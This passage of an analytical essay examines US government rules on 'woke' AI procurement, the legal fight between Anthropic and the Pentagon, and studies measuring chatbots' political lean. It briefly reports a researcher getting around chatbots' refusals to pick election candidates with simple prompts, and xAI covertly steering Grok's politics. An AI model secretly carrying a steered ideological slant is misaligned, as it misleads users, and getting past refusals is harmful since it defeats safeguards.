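The software industry mainly objected that nobody could keep such a promise. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM among others, told GSA that language models produce probable answers, so perfect accuracy is impossible. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 reports in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) that the alliance asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts, which is close to what GSA adopted. A contractors' coalition argued that resellers can't guarantee the neutrality of a model they don't control, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir, which supplies software to the military, asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule.

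Trump's order partly answers the objection about perfect accuracy. It told the budget office to account for technical limits, avoid over-prescription and leave vendors room for different approaches, and a model can satisfy its truth-seeking principle by acknowledging uncertainty. GSA's unqualified "ensure" in June fit those instructions poorly. "Reasonable efforts" fits them better, so the objection has largely succeeded.

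Critics have continued to complain about vagueness. The law firm Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that the March draft had no standard for separating "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure. If a company tests its model for bias against demographic groups, as some state laws require, the government might treat that work as ideology. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she wanted the government to test models for bias but worried that officials could use "unsolicited ideological content" to mean views they dislike.

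A buyer can reasonably reject a tax helpline that volunteers opinions on immigration, whichever side it takes, and the word "unsolicited" limits the test to opinions nobody asked for. Keeping the benchmarks secret also makes sense, since vendors could otherwise train their models to pass. But secrecy makes the vagueness worse, because vendors can't learn from the test what the words mean. Publishing a few sample questions with acceptable and unacceptable answers would solve most of this problem.

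Critics also fear pressure on speech well beyond government. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) argues that the administration's ideological expectations threaten free speech. Others compared the order with China's control of its chatbots, according to MarketBeat's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*. The comparison is overdone, since Chinese rules bind chatbots that the public uses, while an American company can ignore this order by not selling to the government. Still, developers usually build one main model for all customers, and changing it may be cheaper than maintaining a separate federal version. Developers can disclose a bias instead of removing it, but this eases the pressure only if agencies are willing to buy a model with a disclosed bias.

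Some people who share the order's aim would have preferred a different method, as the title of RealClearMarkets' *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict* (2025) suggests. The Gemini case partly supports their view, because public ridicule made Google withdraw the feature 17 months before Trump signed the order.

### Does Grok pass?

The government was buying Grok while it wrote these rules. On 14 July 2025, six days after Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In August the consumer group Public Citizen and its allies asked the budget office to bar Grok, arguing that its record of false and bigoted answers broke the order's requirements. GSA nonetheless agreed in September to offer Grok to federal agencies for 18 months at 42 cents per agency.

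xAI has a better defence than its critics allow. The order gives vendors time to correct a failure, and xAI removed the instructions behind the Hitler posts. Its promise to publish Grok's system prompts also matches one of the forms of disclosure that the order accepts.

xAI's fine-tuning guidance to its tutors about "woke ideology" became public only because a journalist obtained it. If that guidance shaped Grok's answers, xAI deliberately built in an ideological judgement that users could not readily see, which the neutrality principle forbids. xAI could repeat Musk's argument that it was only correcting the training text, but Google could say the same about Gemini's pictures, since it was trying to stop its image generator from showing only one kind of person. An even-handed agency would ask both companies for their fine-tuning guidance. Vought's memo lets agencies ask about training but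 doesn't require it, so Grok can pass the minimum check without anyone looking at that guidance, which is the most relevant evidence.

### Anthropic, the "woke" company

The administration used "woke" most forcefully against Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, in a dispute that had little to do with DEI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had already linked ideological bias with limits on military use in a January 2026 memo on military AI. He wrote that the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that gets in the way of truthful answers. In the next sentence he demanded models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes both passages, along with a critic who asked what objectivity would mean in judging an enemy's intentions.

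Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, and the company refused to relax those terms. Trump called it a "radical left, woke" company, accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the government, and ordered agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate the systems they provide. Soon afterwards, GSA's March draft proposed letting the government use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barring the system from refusing work because of its maker's policies. GSA dropped both terms in June.

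Anthropic's refusal to help with domestic surveillance isn't distinctively progressive. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation and a group of Catholic moral theologians were among those that backed the company in court, while a fellow of the America First Policy Institute backed the government. One can still make a case for calling the refusal woke, because Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution of moral principles, and Trump could say that a private company was imposing its morality on an elected government.

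The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. She agreed that the department could choose its own AI vendor, but found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) quotes her calling the measures "illegal and baseless". She noted that officials were discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work at the same time, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

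On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

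Neither case tested the executive order, but both rulings are relevant to the concern that it will become a political test for vendors. Under both, the government may set its own terms and turn away a company that won't accept them. The judges disagreed about whether the government had gone further than that with Anthropic. By the same reasoning, an agency could probably insist on a neutrality clause, but a vendor that lost its contracts because officials disliked its politics would have grounds to sue.

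Officials have since given conflicting accounts of where the company stands. On 2 September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". A day later the Pentagon's Emil Michael posted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, as FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

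## Do chatbots lean left, and is Grok more neutral?

Most leading chatbots lean somewhat left when they answer questions about American politics, though how far they lean depends heavily on how the tester asks. Grok has leaned left in some tests and right in others.

### The Washington Post test

The best-known figures come from *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), published in The Washington Post in June 2026. The test used 30 questions that researchers at Dartmouth College and Stanford University had written to resemble what people might ask a chatbot, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. Each model had to answer in 30 words or fewer, and a reporter noted whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both.

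The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments: 80% of answers for GPT-5.5 (which then powered ChatGPT), 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Arya belongs to the right-wing social network Gab, which says it built the model on "conservative principles". Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers and was the only model to offer an argument for conquering foreign territory. OpenAI and xAI have since released newer models.

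Musk responded that "Grok is balanced". Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the test, but it gave purely left-leaning ones even more often. On trans rights it took a purely right-leaning position, which Musk shares. One-sided answers in both directions may partly cancel out in an average, but that doesn't help a user who asks about only one subject.

### How the instructions changed the result

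OpenAI said it could not replicate the Post's findings, and Anthropic said that Claude normally has more room for context. A critic then reran the experiment on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing the Post's conditions step by step. The table shows the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | about 80% | 38.0% |
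| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt and no "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Thirty words are usually enough for only one argument. The Post's other instructions weren't about politics, but one told the model not to "give the essay a title". The critic suspects that the word "essay" led the models to argue for one side, though the differences were too small to be sure. Tests of political lean have been fragile for years. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* describes a 2023 finding of liberal bias that reversed when a sceptic swapped the order of Democrats and Republicans in the prompt.

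The critic counted a question as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Judging by the number of answers that remained, the rule removed 11 of the 30 questions. It is reasonable for a case like military conquest, because few Republicans want it and a model that argues against it isn't showing a bias against them. It also holds both parties to the same threshold. But the cutoff is arbitrary, and the critic applied it after the Post had published its results. The critic also used opinion polls to decide which questions are open, so a false belief stays in the test if a third of a party holds it. Still, the critic's case doesn't depend on the rule, since most of the fall came before the critic dropped any questions.

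An answer can mention both sides and still favour one, so the critic had newer OpenAI and Anthropic models grade the last set of answers from the rerun more strictly. By this standard, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left. The Post therefore exaggerated how one-sided these chatbots are in normal use, but it was right that OpenAI's model leaned left. The critic didn't rerun Grok, so the word limit may account for part of its 40% too.

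### Where other tests place Grok

The Dartmouth and Stanford researchers had originally used their questions to learn what the public thought of the models' answers. In May 2025 they published 180,126 judgements by 10,007 Americans on 24 models (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They saw the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models and the next strongest in xAI's, while Google's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

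Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that Grok was the furthest left of the major models when they repeated the study in late summer. The study measures perception, and people can mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. But most of the questions are about values, and Democrats had no partisan reason to imagine a left slant.

Grok's system prompt probably explains part of the gap between these ratings and its reputation. The New York Times also put its 41 polling questions to the version xAI sold to businesses, which lacked the prompts that had shifted most of the public version's answers to the right. According to The Decoder, the business version answered much like ChatGPT and Gemini. The Post and the academics used their own instructions, so they tested something closer to the underlying model than to the chatbot on X.

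Multiple-choice quizzes have given contradictory results. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on two quizzes in late 2025. On the Political Compass, which scores economic and social views separately, Grok had moved clearly to the right since earlier testing, but the Pew Research Center's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Arya was the most conservative chatbot on the Political Compass and landed in Pew's furthest-right category, yet half its answers to the Post were purely left-leaning. Gab may have changed Arya in between, but training can also make a chatbot choose conservative quiz answers without changing how it argues in its own words.

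Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested whether models help both political sides equally well, using 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing perspectives, for instance about Democratic and Republican health policies. A model scores lower if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

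Anthropic was grading its own product, with another Claude model as the judge. But it ranked two rivals above Claude, and GPT-5 agreed with the judge on 92% of the sampled pairs. The comparison was also uneven, because Grok ran with its system prompt while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. A chatbot can also score 96% and still lean politically, because it may write equally good essays for both parties and then take one side when a user asks a plain question.

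Tests that force a model to take a position have put Grok on the right. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-plays, on subjects such as sanctuary cities, with growing pressure to take a stand. Three AI judges scored the replies from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok 4.1 averaged −8, but its scores varied too widely for this lean to be statistically significant.

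The judges gave a deliberately balanced reply 15.5, so zero isn't really neutral on that scale. The scoring also treats moral certainty as a right-wing trait and nuance as left-wing, so a blunt chatbot scores further right than a hesitant one with the same opinions. But bluntness can't be the whole explanation, because Grok also scored about half as high as the others on egalitarianism.

The gap was far larger in October 2026, when the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. The prompt ended with "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

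OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a developer interface rather than ChatGPT. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the consumer apps did refuse to choose, but the study's leader, Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, got around the refusals with simple prompts.

Grok's choices seem to have depended largely on what it looked up. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of its answers. Without web access, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

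What counts as left also depends on the country. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that five were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender.

This evidence doesn't clearly show that Grok is more neutral than its rivals. Recent versions tend to be to the right of most of them, and Gemini has the better claim to neutrality because it did best in the public ratings, the Post's test and Anthropic's. Musk doesn't always market Grok as neutral, either. In March 2026 he and xAI promoted Grok 4.20 as "BASED" and as a chatbot that "doesn't equivocate" (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*), which will often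 require it to take a side.

### Why most models lean left

A chatbot's left lean can come from its training text, the preferences of the people who rate its answers, or a company's deliberate policy. Only the last would match the charge that developers train their models to be woke on purpose.

The best evidence that the lean comes from the training text is that companies with very different politics have ended up with similar models. DeepSeek is Chinese, and Musk and Gab set out to avoid a left lean, yet all three companies' models leaned left in the Post's test. Shared training text explains this more easily than separate decisions to be progressive. Brookings points to Reddit, whose users lean left, and to Wikipedia. The Decoder suggests that Grok may also have learned from other chatbots' output, in which case it could have inherited their lean, whatever first caused it.

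Fine-tuning probably adds to the lean. Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning generally show a shift towards liberal views, although Khetan and Khetan found almost no difference between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that closed commercial models score markedly higher on cultural progressivism than models anybody can download. Raters or company policy may explain the gap, but the two groups differ in many other ways.

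Raters who reward kindness and caution may favour left-leaning answers without meaning to. Companies also train models hard to avoid racist and antisemitic output, which can ruin a product. The critic who reran the Post's test suggests that, because online bigotry often appears alongside ordinary conservative opinion, a model trained to avoid the bigotry may also avoid the opinion. This would be a side effect of a deliberate policy. Conservatives could fairly complain about it, but most people wouldn't call it intentional bias.

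Companies can deliberately steer a chatbot's politics. The researcher David Rozado found that he could move a model to a chosen political position with modest computing power and a small amount of tailored text, as Mind Matters (2024) reports. To show that a company has done this, critics need internal documents, a revealing system prompt or a sudden shift after an update. The fullest evidence of that kind concerns xAI, which pushed Grok to the right. The best example of steering in the other direction is Gemini's image generator, which Google deliberately tuned for diversity.

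Critics have less evidence against ChatGPT. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative watchdog, argues that OpenAI's contracts with mostly left-leaning media outlets show bias "at its core". OpenAI deliberately signed those contracts, but it could have done so for the quality of the reporting, and the watchdog would have to show that they changed ChatGPT's answers.

### When giving both sides misleads

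A company that wants a neutral chatbot still has to decide when to give both sides. Hall told the Post that some questions, such as how fast light travels, have known answers, while most political questions depend on people's values as well as facts. On the death penalty, a chatbot can present both sides without saying anything false. But in February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's memes had harmed society more, it replied that each person should decide for themselves. Google quickly fixed that answer.

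Many disputes mix facts and values. There is ample evidence that tariffs tend to be harmful, and most Republicans cited it before Trump changed the party's position. A chatbot that reports this evidence today will sound left-wing, though it would once have sounded Republican. Whether protecting an industry is worth the cost is partly a question of values.

Training for accuracy may by itself produce a lean. Fulay and colleagues at MIT found in 2024 that reward models, which grade answers during fine-tuning, tended to lean modestly left even when trained only to prefer true statements. Progressives may take this as a sign that the facts favour them, but the models could also have learned to associate a factual style with left-leaning writers.

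The two principles in Trump's order, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, can conflict. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test contradict scientific consensus or human rights, so a both-sides answer would have to play down the facts. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports a May 2025 answer in which Grok wrote that xAI's steps to make it "politically neutral" could amplify climate scepticism, though a chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence of what the company did.

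Someone also has to decide which questions are open. If this depends on party opinion, as under the critic's fringe rule, partisans can reopen a settled question by disagreeing. Experts are a better guide to climate science, but they have no special authority over values. Many scholars add that a middle position is still a position, and usually helps whichever side is already stronger. Hall would use the public's sense of slant to guide the default on questions of value, and have companies publish when their models treat a factual question as settled. This wouldn't end the argument, but users could at least see how a company separates settled questions from open ones.

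### A real bias or a means of pressure?

People who consider the lean a serious problem can make their case without proving that anyone intended it. Members of both parties notice the lean, and a biased chatbot can change minds. In a University of Washington study, Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with help from different versions of ChatGPT, and members of both parties who used a biased version moved towards its side. Companies also had an easy remedy, since the Dartmouth and Stanford researchers found that instructing a model to be neutral reduced the slant people saw. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers as better.

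The companies' reassurances about bias are weaker than they sound. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias, but that is a share of all responses, most of which aren't about politics. Hall argues that companies shouldn't grade themselves, partly because AI judges' ratings of slant often differ from the public's. Still, the immediate effect on elections may be limited. Сизов cites a Pew survey from October 2026 in which only 8% of Americans said they used chatbots for election information.

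Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, argued in letters to AI companies that the charge of left-wing bias is a means of pressure. He wrote that Republicans "mistake fact-based outcomes for bias against conservatives", and that the government was using its buying power to push companies towards its own views. He also quoted a Grok response stating that xAI had tried to train it to "appeal to the right". If the administration's concern with bias were selective, that would support his suspicion, and it did buy Grok after xAI had openly adjusted the chatbot's politics.

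Companies have an obvious reason to respond to the pressure. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its neutrality test as the administration stepped up its campaign. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* treated a training goal about respecting "traditional values and institutions" as a sign that Anthropic was adapting Claude to current political demands. But the sentence stating that goal also mentions "more progressive viewpoints", and the company says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, a year before Trump returned to office.

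Markey's argument about facts works for climate change but not for the death penalty, which no fact can settle. His suspicion about motives is easier to test, because officials who want neutral AI should object as strongly to a model that picks Republicans 92% of the time as to one that picks Democrats 97% of the time.
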